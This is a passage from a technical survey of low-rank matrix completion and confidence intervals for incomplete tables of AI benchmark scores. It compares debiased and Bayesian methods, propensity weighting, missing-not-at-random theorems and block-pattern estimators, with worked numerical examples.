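| Chernozhukov and colleagues | Runs least squares on estimated patterns | Yes, by models | Independent across models |

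Sample splitting is one way to prove that errors in the patterns have little effect. *Inference for Low-rank Completion without Sample Splitting with Application to Treatment Effect* (2023), by Choi, Kwon and Liao, proves this without splitting by comparing the actual fit with a hypothetical one that leaves out the noise of a single column. The hypothetical fit is independent of that noise, and the difference between the two fits is negligible in large samples. Chen, Fan and colleagues use the same leave-one-out idea.

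### Inference about factors

Chen, Fan and colleagues also derive a distribution for the estimated factors. They split each singular value equally between the two factor matrices, so that $F=UD^{1/2}$ and $W=VD^{1/2}$. After the estimated factors are rotated to best match the true ones, the error in each model's factors is approximately normal with covariance $\frac{\sigma^2}{p}D^{-1}$. Factors with larger singular values therefore have smaller errors.

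However, computing this rotation requires the true factors, so the theorem gives no interval for "model A's first factor". In the earlier example of rotated axes, a narrow interval around the model's 3 units of mathematics would be valid for only one of the two choices of axes.

Inference is possible for quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, such as the similarity $\sum_k f_{ak}f_{bk}$ between two models. In the 1,000 by 1,000 simulations, the 95% intervals for these similarities had average coverage of 92.3% to 94.6%, about the same as for single cells. But the similarity depends on how the singular values are divided between factors and loadings. Doubling every model's value on one capability and halving the loadings on it changes the similarity without changing any score. The space that the factors span and their combined contribution to a score do not depend on this division.

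An interval for a named capability needs further restrictions. With two factors, rotation leaves one angle undetermined. Assuming that a particular mathematics benchmark has no loading on the second factor would fix the angle, but not the signs of the factors. If the capabilities may also be correlated and have their own units, two factors need four restrictions. The interval must also account for the error in estimating the axes from the chosen benchmarks. If scores on the mathematics benchmark also depended on programming skill, the interval would be for the wrong quantity, and this would be undetectable from the scores if there were only just enough restrictions to fix the axes.

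### Choosing the number of factors

In practice the analyst estimates the rank $r$ from the same scores, for example by counting large singular values, and then computes intervals as if $r$ had been known. The formulas do not account for error in that estimate.

Suppose again that there are 100 models, 50 benchmarks, a fill rate of 20% and noise of 2 points. After rescaling by $1/p$, the largest singular value of the noise is about 76. A factor that typically contributes $g$ points to a score has a singular value of $70.7g$, so it is hard to distinguish from noise when $g$ is below about 1.1. If the analyst keeps one strong factor but misses another that adds or subtracts 1 point in every cell, the interval for a missing score extends 1.5 points either side of the estimate, and its coverage falls to roughly 75%. The same weak-factor problem arises in panel regression, where it affects inference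 about a coefficient instead of a missing score.

If too many factors are chosen, the extra factor fits the largest pattern in the noise, and the formula counts it as a real capability. The variance estimate rises, but no theorem justifies the normal approximation any longer, because the weakest factor's true singular value is zero. A factor close to the detection limit would be included in some samples and left out of others. The estimate then follows a mixture of two distributions, and neither of the corresponding intervals describes it properly.

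In experiments, Xia and Yuan found that their intervals were robust to reasonable estimates of the rank, but they could not prove why. An analyst can recompute the intervals with one more factor and with one fewer. If the intervals move by more than their width, the choice of rank adds more uncertainty than the noise does.

### Debiased and Bayesian intervals in simulations

Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution on the factors and loadings, then update it using the scores. A credible interval contains a stated share of the updated probability. Mai (2021), in *Simulation comparisons between Bayesian and de-biased estimators in low-rank matrix completion*, compared credible intervals with the debiased intervals of Chen, Fan and colleagues. One Bayesian version was given the rank, and the other allowed up to ten factors and adjusted their sizes. The noise had a standard deviation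 of 1. The coverage rates below come from a 2023 revision and average over 100 simulated data sets. The debiased intervals were meant to cover the true values 95% of the time, and the Bayesian ones 89%.

| True matrix | Missing cells | Debiased | Bayesian, rank known | Bayesian, flexible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2, 100 × 100 | 20% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Rank 2, 100 × 100 | 50% | 94.1% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
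| Rank 2, 100 × 100 | 80% | 58.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Rank 2, 100 × 1,000 | 80% | 64.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Rank 5, 100 × 100 | 80% | 38.5% | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| Approximately rank 2, 100 × 100 | 20% | 70.4% | 69.3% | 55.9% |
| Approximately rank 2, 100 × 100 | 50% | 49.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Approximately rank 2, 100 × 100 | 80% | 33.0% | 89.5% | 81.3% |

Mai concludes that the Bayesian intervals are more reliable, but the coverage of the debiased intervals for exact rank 2 is hard to reconcile with the variance formula. With 20% of the cells missing, the average squared error was 0.051, close to the 0.050 that the formula predicts, so intervals of the right width should have had about 95% coverage. They had 99.9%. Dividing by the missing share instead of the observed share would explain the pattern. The intervals would then be twice the correct width at 20% missing, correct at 50% and half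 the correct width at 80%, which implies coverage of about 99.99%, 95% and 67%. If so, the low coverage at 80% missing comes mostly from the wrong width. Chen, Fan and colleagues found coverage of 92.3% to 93.9% with the same share missing, though in much larger matrices.

*Numerical comparisons between Bayesian and frequentist low-rank matrix completion* (Mai, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gave no coverage rates because the debiased intervals had always contained the true value.

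The Bayesian intervals are too wide in the exact low-rank cases, with coverage of up to 99.9% when it should be 89%. The method raises the likelihood, which measures how well a matrix explains the scores, to a power below 1, and this widens the intervals by giving the data less weight. At the stated setting the power is 1/4, which would roughly double the intervals' width and raise coverage to about 99.9%.

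In the rank-5 case, the debiased estimate itself was inaccurate, so a wrong interval width cannot explain the failure. With 80% of the cells missing from a 100 by 100 matrix, the estimate's average squared error was 3.5, seven times what the formula predicts. The Bayesian version with known rank had an average squared error of 1.1. A table of this size, with about 20 scores per row for five factors, is too sparse for the large-sample approximation.

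Neither kind of interval was reliable for the approximately low-rank matrices, which are the closest to realistic score tables. Mai added 50 weak factors that together contribute about 0.7 to a typical cell. With 20% of cells missing, the random error in the rank-2 part has a standard deviation of only 0.22, so an interval that allows for that error alone will often miss the true value. The flexible Bayesian intervals could use up to ten factors, but they covered only 56% of true values in this case.

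## Theorems for cells that are not missing at random

The theorems on recovery and intervals for incomplete tables assume that the cells with scores are chosen at random, but in practice people choose them. The first check is therefore whether the filled cells determine the empty ones.

### What links two groups of models

Suppose that older models took only older benchmarks, that newer models took only newer ones, and that the scores contain no noise and depend only on offsets.

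| | Old 1 | Old 2 | New 1 | New 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | | |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | | |
| Model C | | | 50 | 30 |
| Model D | | | 40 | 20 |

Model C could be as good as model A, if New 1 is 30 points harder than Old 1. Or C could be 15 points better than A, if New 1 is 45 points harder. Both explanations fit every score, but the first predicts 80 for C on Old 1 and the second predicts 95. More scores inside the two blocks would not show which explanation is correct.

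Software still returns an answer in this case. Soft-Impute starts with zeros in the empty cells, and they stay zero because each layer of a table made of two separate blocks lies within one block. The interactive part of every cross-group estimate is therefore zero, and the relative level of the groups depends on how the program happens to set the offsets.

One linking cell is enough when there are only offsets. If C takes Old 1 and scores 95, the other seven empty cells can be calculated. With noise, however, the error in that score affects every comparison between the groups. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and there are $k$ linking cells, the shared error has a standard deviation of at least $2/\sqrt k$, so reducing it to half a point takes at least 16 linking cells. A table with one factor and no offsets also needs only one linking cell, if its score is not zero.

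Two factors need more linking cells. The scores in each group determine its factors only up to a choice of axes and units, so the groups are connected by a 2 by 2 matrix $A$ of four unknown numbers. The score of new model $i$ on old benchmark $j$ is $f_i^\top A\,w_j$, so each such linking cell gives one equation for $A$.

For example, take the offsets as known and choose the new group's axes so that model C is at $(1,0)$ and model D at $(0,1)$. Scores on the new benchmarks put a third model, E, halfway between them at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Suppose that C is 6 points above its offset on an old mathematics benchmark and equal to its offset on an old programming benchmark, while D is 2 points above on mathematics and 4 above on programming. Then E must be 4 points above on mathematics and 2 above on programming, although it took neither test. If C takes four old benchmarks and D takes none,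 there are again four links, but they give information only about C.

Links can also be too weak to be useful. A new model at $(3,-2)$ is more extreme than C and D, and its estimate is three times C's score minus twice D's. This combination multiplies the noise in the linking scores by $\sqrt{13}$, about 3.6.

In general, $r$ factors require $r^2$ links, or $(r+1)^2$ if there are also unknown offsets. With three factors and offsets, the minimum is 16 links, which could come from testing four new models on four old benchmarks, for example. The linking models and benchmarks must also vary in every factor. *Matrix Completion, Counterfactuals, and Factor Analysis of Missing Data* (Bai and Ng, 2019) describes a case in which the fully observed units respond to one factor and all the others respond to a different one, a problem that no amount of data of this kind can fix.

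### Unequal sampling that ignores the scores

Suppose enough links exist, but evaluators run some benchmarks more often than others for reasons unrelated to scores, such as cost. An evaluator has 50 cheap benchmarks, each with a propensity of 80%, and 50 expensive ones, each with a propensity of 20%. One model beats the average by 2 points on every cheap benchmark and by 6 on every expensive one. The model gets scores on 40 cheap benchmarks and 10 expensive ones, and the evaluator fits a single offset to those scores by weighted least squares.

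| Weight on a score with propensity $p$ | Cheap | Expensive | Fitted advantage | Equals the true average over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | Filled cells |
| $1/p$ | 1.25 | 5 | 4.0 | All cells |
| $(1-p)/p$ | 0.25 | 4 | 5.2 | Empty cells |

The second row is inverse-propensity weighting. Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, apply it to the nuclear-norm estimator by minimising

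$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\frac{(Y_{ij}-L_{ij})^2}{p_{ij}}+\lambda\|L\|_* .$$

Each cell enters the sum with probability $p_{ij}$ and has weight $1/p_{ij}$ when it does, so for any fixed $L$ the expected misfit equals the misfit on the complete table. Athey and colleagues propose the weights in the third row because an analyst filling gaps cares about the fit on cells like the missing ones.

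Weighting makes the average less precise, because a few scores then carry most of the information. With weights of $1/p$, the average of the 50 scores in the example is as precise as an average of 32 equally weighted ones, and with weights of $(1-p)/p$ it is as precise as an average of 15. Weights are also unnecessary if the fitted model is rich enough. A model with a factor for the contrast between cheap and expensive benchmarks would reproduce both the 2 points and the 6, whatever the weights. Weights mainly help when the fitted model is too simple, and the penalty tends to make it too simple.

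Dividing by the sum of $1/p_{ij}$ over the filled cells, instead of by $nm$, gives an estimate of the error that varies less but is slightly biased. The choice doesn't affect fitting, because it only rescales $\lambda$. Ma and Chen use this version to report test errors.

A weighted nuclear norm changes the penalty instead of the misfit. Suppose that each propensity is a rate for the model times a rate for the benchmark, $p_{ij}=g_ih_j$, and let $G$ and $H$ be diagonal matrices of these rates. The penalty becomes $\lambda\|G^{1/2}LH^{1/2}\|_*$. Leaving noise aside, the average misfit for a true matrix $M$ is

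$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}g_ih_j(M_{ij}-L_{ij})^2=\tfrac12\|G^{1/2}MH^{1/2}-G^{1/2}LH^{1/2}\|_F^2 .$$

In terms of the rescaled matrix $G^{1/2}LH^{1/2}$, this is the ordinary problem for a complete table, so the solution subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value. With one factor, every entry then shrinks by the same percentage. With the plain nuclear norm and a small penalty, the percentage shrinkage is about four times as large on a benchmark with a 10% fill rate as on one with 40%. Negahban and Wainwright use the weighted norm in the general version of their theorem. The weighted norm never divides by a propensity, so rarely tested cells do not make it unstable.

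Neither kind of weighting helps if a cell's propensity is zero, meaning the cell has no chance of being observed. This is the case, for example, if a developer withdrew a model before the benchmark came out.

### Estimating propensities from the pattern

The propensities are usually unknown, but the observation pattern provides evidence about them. If we write 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one, the pattern is itself a complete matrix. Ma and Chen assume that each propensity is $p_{ij}=1/(1+e^{-A_{ij}})$ and that the matrix $A$ satisfies two conditions:

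- Its nuclear norm is at most $\theta\sqrt{nm}$ for some constant $\theta$.
- No entry exceeds a constant $\alpha$ in size, which keeps every propensity away from 0 and 1.

These conditions hold, for example, if models and benchmarks fall into a few groups and the propensity depends only on the groups. Ma and Chen estimate $A$ by maximum likelihood under matching limits on its nuclear norm and entries, then use the estimated propensities as weights. They also assume the scores are bounded.

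This approach allows propensities to depend on the underlying scores, as long as the matrix of propensities is simple. It also requires the cells to be filled independently of one another, given the propensities. A developer who reports scores for either all ten benchmarks in a suite or none of them violates this condition.

Let $\tau\ge\theta$ be the limit that the analyst sets on the nuclear norm. The average squared error of the estimated propensities is then, with high probability, at most

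$$4e\,\tau\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt m}\right).$$

For 100 models, 50 benchmarks and $A$ of rank one with $\alpha=2$, we can set $\tau=2$, and the bound is 5.2. A squared error between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for a table of this size. The bound on the error of the weighted misfit shrinks even more slowly, as the inverse fourth root of the dimensions, so halving it requires 16 times as many models and 16 times as many benchmarks.

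### Propensity as a function of the true value

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities*, rescale all values to lie between −1 and 1 and assume that a cell with true value $m_{ij}$ is filled with probability $f(m_{ij})$, where $f$ is an unknown function shared by all cells. They also assume that, given the true values, cells are filled independently of one another and of the noise.

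Their first estimator uses a ratio. If empty cells count as zero, the expected entry of the table is $f(m_{ij})\,m_{ij}$, and the expected entry of the pattern of ones and zeros is $f(m_{ij})$. Dividing the first by the second gives $m_{ij}$. For example, suppose a true score of 75%, rescaled to 0.5, has a propensity of 80%, and a true score of 25%, rescaled to −0.5, has a propensity of 20%. The expected entries of the table are 0.4 and −0.1, and dividing them by 0.8 and 0.2 recovers 0.5 and −0.5.

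One cell is not enough to estimate its own expected value, so Bhattacharya and Chatterjee also use similar cells. They take the singular value decompositions of the zero-filled table and the pattern of observed cells separately, and keep only the components with large singular values. This works because a low-rank matrix is close to a matrix of constant blocks once its rows and columns are suitably reordered. Applying a smooth function $f$ to every entry preserves the blocks, so the propensities are approximately low-rank too. This structure follows from the rank of the score matrix and the smoothness of $f$, whereas Ma and Chen have to assume it.

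The estimator's average squared error goes to zero as both dimensions grow, if the rank stays bounded and $f$ is smooth and never zero at the values that occur. Two low-rank matrices that both explain the data must therefore be nearly equal in large tables, so identification is not a problem there. In small tables the estimator can fail completely, because it drops every singular value below about $2.02\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$. This threshold is 20.2 for 100 models and 50 benchmarks. If scores fill 20% of the cells evenly, the largest singular value of the pattern of filled cells is about 15, so the method drops them all and estimates every score as 50%.

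The second estimator minimises the nuclear norm among matrices that match the observed scores and have all entries between −1 and 1. When the scores are noise-free, it is more accurate than the first estimator. Its consistency proof requires noise-free scores, and it may do badly when they are noisy.

Given good estimates of the scores, one can also estimate $f$ by grouping the cells by estimated score and computing the fill rate in each group. Similar rates across the groups would suggest that the propensity does not depend on the score. This check assumes that all cells share the same $f$, which is doubtful when several developers decide separately what to publish.

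### Comparing pairs of published scores

In both approaches so far, a cell's propensity may depend on its true value but not on the noise in its score. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (A, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction. "Nonignorable" is another name for missing not at random. The paper assumes that a cell with measured score $x$ is reported with probability $a_{ij}\,\pi(x)$, where $\pi$ is an unknown function common to all cells and the constants $a_{ij}$ can take any values that keep the probabilities valid.

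The scores follow a density proportional to $\exp(x\,m_{ij}+f(x))$, where $f$ is another unknown common function and the parameters $m_{ij}$ form a low-rank matrix. If the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, $m_{ij}$ is the true score divided by $\sigma^2$.

Take two reported scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from cells with parameters $m_1$ and $m_2$. Compare the probability of the observed arrangement with that of the reverse, in which the two scores trade places. The terms for $\pi$, $f$ and the constants are the same in both and cancel, so the odds are

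$$\exp\big((x_1-x_2)(m_1-m_2)\big).$$

For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, true scores of 70 and 68 differ by 0.5 in the parameter. If the two reported scores are 3 points apart, the odds that the higher one belongs to the cell with the higher true score are $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5 to 1, whatever the reporting rule.

The estimator combines these comparisons with a nuclear-norm penalty, and the resulting optimization problem is convex. A complete 100 by 50 table has 12.5 million pairs of cells. A and colleagues compare only cells in the same row or column, which leaves 370,000 pairs.

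Comparisons give the differences between scores, so they determine the matrix only up to an added constant. The reported scores alone cannot determine that constant. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points and, over the relevant range, each extra point multiplies the chance of publication by 1.65. The published scores then have the same distribution as if every true score were 2 points higher and publication did not depend on the score. The method can therefore rank models on a benchmark but cannot estimate the percentage a missing score would be.

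When the largest and smallest propensities differ by at most a constant factor, the average squared error in the differences is of order $r\max(n,m)/|\Omega|$, up to logarithms. No method can do much better, even when cells are missing completely at random. More uneven testing weakens the guarantee, since halving the smallest propensity while the largest stays fixed quadruples the bound on the root-mean-square error.

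Two assumptions are hard to accept for AI scores. The first is a common $f$, which gives every cell the same noise variance, although short benchmarks are noisier than long ones. The second is that each cell's score and whether it is published are independent of the scores and publication decisions in every other cell. This fails if a developer publishes a result only when it beats a rival's.

### Blocks and staggered patterns

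Econometricians have studied missing cells that form a fixed pattern, instead of assigning each cell a probability of being missing. They estimate what would have happened to people, firms or states without a policy, and those outcomes are missing from the date the policy starts. The missing cells form a block if the units adopt the policy on the same date, and a staggered pattern if they adopt it on different dates. A score table would have a staggered pattern if every model took each new benchmark until its developer withdrew the model.

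Athey and colleagues apply the nuclear-norm penalty to the whole table. Each unit has a random last observed period, independent of the other units. In terms of models and benchmarks, let $p_c$ be the probability of a complete row for the model least likely to have one. If no entry of the true matrix exceeds $L_{\max}$ in size, then with high probability the root-mean-square error is at most

$$\frac{C}{p_c}\max\left[L_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(n+m)}{n}},\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{r\log(n+m)}{m}},\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{r\log^3(n+m)}{n}}\,\right].$$

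The bound depends on $p_c$ because the score matrix may have only one nonzero row, and if that row's model leaves early, no method can recover its later scores. For 100 models, 50 benchmarks and $p_c=0.2$, the first term alone exceeds $L_{\max}$ even with $C=1$, so the bound guarantees nothing better than predicting zero would. If some model was certain to be withdrawn before the last benchmark appeared, $p_c$ is zero and there is no bound.

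Bai and Ng avoid both the penalty and the probabilities. Their method requires $n_0$ models that took every benchmark and $m_0$ benchmarks that every model took, and it works as follows:

1. Estimate loadings for all the benchmarks from the $n_0$ complete rows.
2. Estimate factors for all the models from the $m_0$ complete columns.
3. The two steps use different axes. Find the rotation between them by regression on the part of the table where the complete rows and columns cross.
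4. Multiply the factors, the rotation and the loadings to fill the empty cells.

The error in a missing cell is of order $1/\sqrt{n_0}+1/\sqrt{m_0}$ and is approximately normal in large samples. If the factors are evenly spread and the noise is independent with equal variance, the average variance of the error is about $r\sigma^2(1/n_0+1/m_0)$. With 20 complete models, 10 complete benchmarks, three factors and noise of 2 points, this variance is about 1.8. Filling 20% of a 100 by 50 table at random gives the same variance with 1,000 scores. The block pattern requires 1,800 scores in a table of that size, but it does not require random sampling.

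The factors must be strong in every part of the table, including the missing part. The theory also requires $\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$ to be small compared with both $n_0$ and $m_0$, and in this example it equals $m_0$. The method cannot run without complete rows and columns, which a sparse random pattern almost never has.

Xiong and Pelger (2019), in *Large Dimensional Latent Factor Modeling with Missing Observations*, require every pair of units to be observed together in at least a fixed fraction of the periods, instead of requiring complete rows. They estimate each pair's covariance from these shared periods, extract loadings from the resulting matrix, and regress each period's available outcomes on those loadings to get its factors. With models as units and 20% of cells filled at random, two models share 2 of 50 benchmarks on average. With benchmarks as units, two benchmarks share 4 of 100 models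 on average. Older and newer models that have no benchmark in common violate the condition when models are the units.

Xiong and Pelger's theory lets the pattern of missing cells depend on the characteristics of the units but not on those of the periods, or the reverse if the analyst swaps their roles. An evaluator may therefore test strong models more often, or use certain benchmarks more often. The theory doesn't cover an evaluator who matches strong models to hard benchmarks, because the pattern then depends on the characteristics of both. Xiong and Pelger also offer a version with inverse-propensity weights, which is more robust when the statistical model is wrong in some respects but generally less precise.

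For staggered patterns, *Entrywise Inference for Missing Panel Data* (Yan and Wainwright, 2024) gives a confidence interval for each missing entry. The method uses only simple matrix algebra and singular value decompositions, and the paper proves that the width of the intervals matches a lower bound for the particular matrix.

### A few missing cells at a time

Choi and Yuan (2023) return to the nuclear norm in *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random*, but apply it to small pieces of the table. They start by observing that the positions of the missing cells hardly matter when there are very few of them.

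Their Theorem 2.1 treats the pattern as fixed and the noise as independent across cells, with equal variance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The matrix has rank $r$, incoherence $\mu$, condition number $\kappa$ and smallest nonzero singular value $d_{\min}$. Let $|\Omega^c|$ be the number of empty cells, and read $\ll$ as "at most a small constant times". The conditions are:

- (i) $\sigma\kappa^2\sqrt{\mu r}\,\max\{n\sqrt{\log n},\,m\sqrt{\log m}\}\ll d_{\min}\min\{\sqrt n,\sqrt m\}$
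- (ii) $\kappa^4\mu^2r^2\max\{n\log^3n,\,m\log^3m\}\ll\min\{n^2,m^2\}$
- (iii) $|\Omega^c|\,\kappa^2\mu r\ll\min\{n,m\}$

With high probability, the largest error in any cell is then at most

$$C\sigma\mu r^{3/2}\kappa^2\,\frac{\max\{\sqrt{\log n},\sqrt{\log m}\}}{\min\{\sqrt n,\sqrt m\}} .$$

Condition (i) requires the weakest factor's singular value to be large relative to the noise. In a square table with bounded $\kappa$, $\mu$ and $r$, it must exceed $\sigma\sqrt n$ by a logarithmic factor, whereas a strong factor's singular value is of order $n$. The theorem therefore covers factors much weaker than those Bai and Ng require.

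Condition (ii) requires the table to be large and not too elongated. A table of 100 models and 50 benchmarks fails it even with $\kappa=\mu=r=1$, because $100\log^3100\approx 9{,}800$ exceeds $50^2=2{,}500$.

Condition (iii) limits the number of gaps. No entry of an incoherent matrix exceeds $\mu r\kappa d_{\min}/\sqrt{nm}$, so setting $|\Omega^c|$ entries to zero changes each singular value by at most $|\Omega^c|$ times this bound. The condition keeps that change well below $d_{\min}$, so filling the gaps with zeros cannot hide a factor or create a false one of similar size. For a 100 by 50 table with three factors and $\kappa=\mu=1$, the number of gaps must be far below 17.

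Real tables have many more gaps, so Choi and Yuan divide the gaps into small groups and estimate each group separately. Suppose 20 models took all 50 benchmarks and the other 80 took only the first 10. To estimate model 21's score on benchmark 11, they take the 20 complete models plus model 21, and the first 10 benchmarks plus benchmark 11. This gives a 21 by 11 table with one empty cell, which they fill using the nuclear-norm estimator. Repeating this for all 3,200 empty cells fills the full table. Larger groups save computation, but condition (iii) applies to each small table, so the groups must be very small.

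For a block pattern, the bound on the largest error has the same form as before, with $n_0$ and $m_0$ in place of $n$ and $m$ and a slightly higher power of $\kappa$. It also requires the factors of the complete models to be spread roughly like those of all the models, and the loadings of the complete benchmarks roughly like those of all the benchmarks. If no complete model is relatively strong at programming, the small tables contain almost no information about the programming factor.

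In a staggered pattern, an estimator can fill each group of gaps using the largest complete block that borders it, while the method of Bai and Ng uses the same block for every group. Suppose 20 models took all 50 benchmarks, 30 took the first 40, and 50 took the first 10. The table below gives large-sample standard errors for three factors and noise of 2 points, assuming evenly spread factors, no shrinkage and no re-estimation.

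| Missing cells | Block used by Bai and Ng | Error (points) | Block used by Choi and Yuan | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 models on benchmarks 41–50 | 20 × 10 | 1.3 | 20 × 40 | 0.9 |
| 50 models on benchmarks 11–40 | 20 × 10 | 1.3 | 50 × 10 | 1.2 |
| 50 models on benchmarks 41–50 | 20 × 10 | 1.3 | 20 × 10 | 1.3 |

Choi and Yuan also argue that fitting small tables works better than fitting the whole table at once, because the error bound for the whole-table fit is of order $\sqrt{m/n}+\sqrt{1/m}$, which does not vanish as a square table grows. However, Athey and colleagues state a stronger bound for the whole-table fit, which does vanish if $p_c$ stays fixed. The clearer advantage is that Choi and Yuan bound the error in every cell, not only the average error.

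To get confidence intervals, they debias each small table as Chen, Fan and colleagues do, but without dividing by a propensity, because nearly every cell of the small table is filled. Under stricter versions of the conditions, the debiased estimates are approximately normal, both for single cells and for averages over groups of models.

Grouping depends on finding complete blocks. In a 100 by 50 table with 20% of cells filled at random, a typical empty cell belongs to a model with scores on 10 benchmarks and a benchmark with scores from 20 models. With three factors, estimating the cell requires at least three of those 20 models to have scores on the same three of those 10 benchmarks. The expected number of such three-by-three blocks is only 0.07, so the method cannot be used for almost any empty cell. Estimates for a sparse table have to rely on the theorems for random sampling or on another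 source of structure.

### Choosing before and after seeing the score

Most of these theorems let missingness depend on a score's true value but not on its noise. Athey and colleagues let the distribution of each unit's last observed period depend on the true matrix but require the dates to be independent of the noise. Choi and Yuan treat the pattern of missing scores as fixed, which has the same effect because someone who knew the true values could have chosen the pattern. Bai and Ng state no rule for how gaps arise, but they assume the noise averages zero within the blocks they use. A developer who skips a benchmark because the model is bad at it can therefore satisfy the noise condition, but one who runs the benchmark and hides a disappointing result does not, because the result includes the noise.

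Suppose two models have true scores of 70 and 74, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, and developers publish only scores of at least 72. The weaker model's published scores average 73.1 and the stronger model's 74.6, so the 4-point gap shrinks to 1.5 points. Inverse-propensity weights do not correct this, even with the true propensities of 16% and 84%, because each model's published scores all get the same weight, which leaves their average unchanged. The low-rank fit cannot remove the bias either if the same rule applies throughout the table.

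The pairwise method of A and colleagues can handle this case. A cut-off at 72 shared by all developers is one possible function $\pi$, so comparisons between published scores still reflect the true gap of 4 points, though not the level of either score. If each developer has its own cut-off, they no longer share one function and the argument fails.

An evaluator can publish every result and still violate the noise condition. If the evaluator runs a hard benchmark only on models that pass an easier one and reports all results, the hard scores are missing at random. But some of the models with complete rows passed by luck, so their easy scores are too high on average. A method that relies on complete rows carries this error into its estimates. The evaluator could avoid this by choosing models on grounds unrelated to the noise in the table, such as price or release date, or by rerunning the easy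 benchmark and entering only the new score.

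## Simulations and experiments with hidden entries

The theorems guarantee almost nothing for a table of 100 models and 50 benchmarks, but a method can be much more accurate than its guarantee. To measure a method's actual accuracy, researchers hide some cells of a table whose values they know and compare the estimates with the hidden values. Some researchers simulate the whole table, while others use real data, such as cigarette sales or film ratings, and choose only which cells to hide.

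### Masked panels

Athey and colleagues used annual cigarette sales per person in 38 US states over 31 years. They pretended that some states had adopted a new policy, hid those states' sales from that year on, and predicted them with the nuclear-norm estimator and four rivals:

- Difference-in-differences uses only additive effects, one offset per state and one per year.
- Horizontal regression predicts a state's sales from its own earlier years, with coefficients learned from the states that have complete records.
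- Vertical regression predicts a state's sales from other states' sales in the same year, with coefficients learned from the years before the policy.
- Synthetic control is a vertical regression whose coefficients can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average of other states.

Both regressions penalised large coefficients. In a score matrix, horizontal regression would predict a model's score from its results on other benchmarks, and vertical regression would predict it from other models' results on the same benchmark.

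Offsets alone generally did poorly, so the sales data contain interactive structure worth estimating. When all the adopting states started in the same early year, vertical regression was best, while horizontal regression and synthetic control did badly. When the shared start year was late, every method except difference-in-differences did well. When states adopted in different years, the nuclear norm was clearly best, and vertical regression did about as badly as offsets alone. Athey and colleagues attribute the nuclear norm's advantage here to its use of the adopting states' earlier sales as additional data.

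Their other experiment varied the shape of the table. From daily returns on 2,453 stocks, they built tables of 4,900 cells, ranging from 490 stocks over 10 days to 10 stocks over 490 days. They then hid the second half of the days for a random half of the stocks, leaving 75% of the cells filled. With 490 stocks and 10 days, horizontal regression can be fitted on 245 complete stocks to predict a later day from the five early ones. Vertical regression must estimate weights for 245 stocks from only five days, and it did poorly. With 10 stocks and 490 days, the reverse was true. The nuclear norm matched the better regression at both extremes and beat both when the table was roughly square, where each regression has about 35 predictors and 35 observations.

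A table of 100 models and 50 benchmarks has almost the same number of cells as the stock tables, and its shape is closer to the square case than to either extreme, but it would have far more gaps. The stock experiment also provides little evidence about variation over time, because Athey and colleagues drew 50 random sets of stocks for each shape but always used the same days.

### How large a missing block can be

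*Exact Error in Matrix Completion* (Capponi and Stojnic, 2024) calculates the error for a square table with one square block of missing cells and no noise. The estimator minimises the nuclear norm while matching every observed cell.

With a single factor, their condition for exact recovery has a simple form. Let $\theta$ be the share of the factor's sum of squares that belongs to models with missing scores, and $\phi$ the share of the loadings' sum of squares that belongs to benchmarks with missing scores. Recovery requires

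$$\theta+\phi\le 1 .$$

In a two-by-two table, this is again the condition $bc\le a^2$, and it has the same form as the rule for regressors that vary only by model.

In the earlier block pattern, 20 of 100 models took all 50 benchmarks and the other 80 took only the first 10. With one evenly spread factor, $\theta=\phi=0.8$, so the condition fails. Minimising the nuclear norm then recovers only a quarter of the factor's true contribution in each missing cell, 1.5 points instead of 6, even though the data contain no noise. The four-step method of Bai and Ng would recover the full 6 points. Choi and Yuan's approach of filling one cell at a time would too, because it can use a table of 21 models and 11 benchmarks, where the two shares are only 1/21 and 1/11.

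With several factors, some combination of them may be concentrated in the models with missing scores. In the worst case, where the row patterns and column patterns coincide, no combination may have more than half of its sum of squares there. Capponi and Stojnic assume that the patterns point in random directions. If the block covers a share $b$ of the rows and of the columns, a large $n$ by $n$ table of rank $r$ then meets the requirement when

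$$\frac rn\le\frac12-\sqrt{b(1-b)} .$$

The table below applies this formula to matrices with 100 rows and 100 columns. The last column is for matrices that are only approximately low-rank, with five strong factors and a tail of weak ones that have equal singular values. The error is the root-mean-square error in the missing cells, divided by the tail's root-mean-square contribution to a cell.

| Missing block | Share of cells missing | Highest rank recovered in the worst case | Worst-case error with five strong factors |
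|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.25% | 28 | 4.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 1% | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 4% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 30 × 30 | 9% | 4 | No finite bound |
| 40 × 40 | 16% | 1 | No finite bound |

Up to a threshold, the error per missing cell falls as the hidden block grows, because doubling the block's side roughly doubles the total squared error but quadruples the number of missing cells. The total only doubles because the worst-case tail has its largest entries on the diagonal, one per row, as if each model behaved unusually on one benchmark. A block on the diagonal therefore hides one of these entries for each of its rows. Past the threshold, which is about 28 rows for five factors, the error can be arbitrarily large.

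The method, not a lack of data, causes the breakdown. When a 30 by 30 block is missing, the 70 complete rows and 70 complete columns are normally enough to determine a noise-free matrix of rank up to 70.

Capponi and Stojnic checked the formula on 40 by 40 matrices with a 4 by 4 block missing. The strong singular values were 50 and the weak ones 1. They also simulated tables whose row and column patterns were independent, which they consider closer to real data.

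| Strong factors | Worst case, formula | Worst case, simulation | Independent patterns, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
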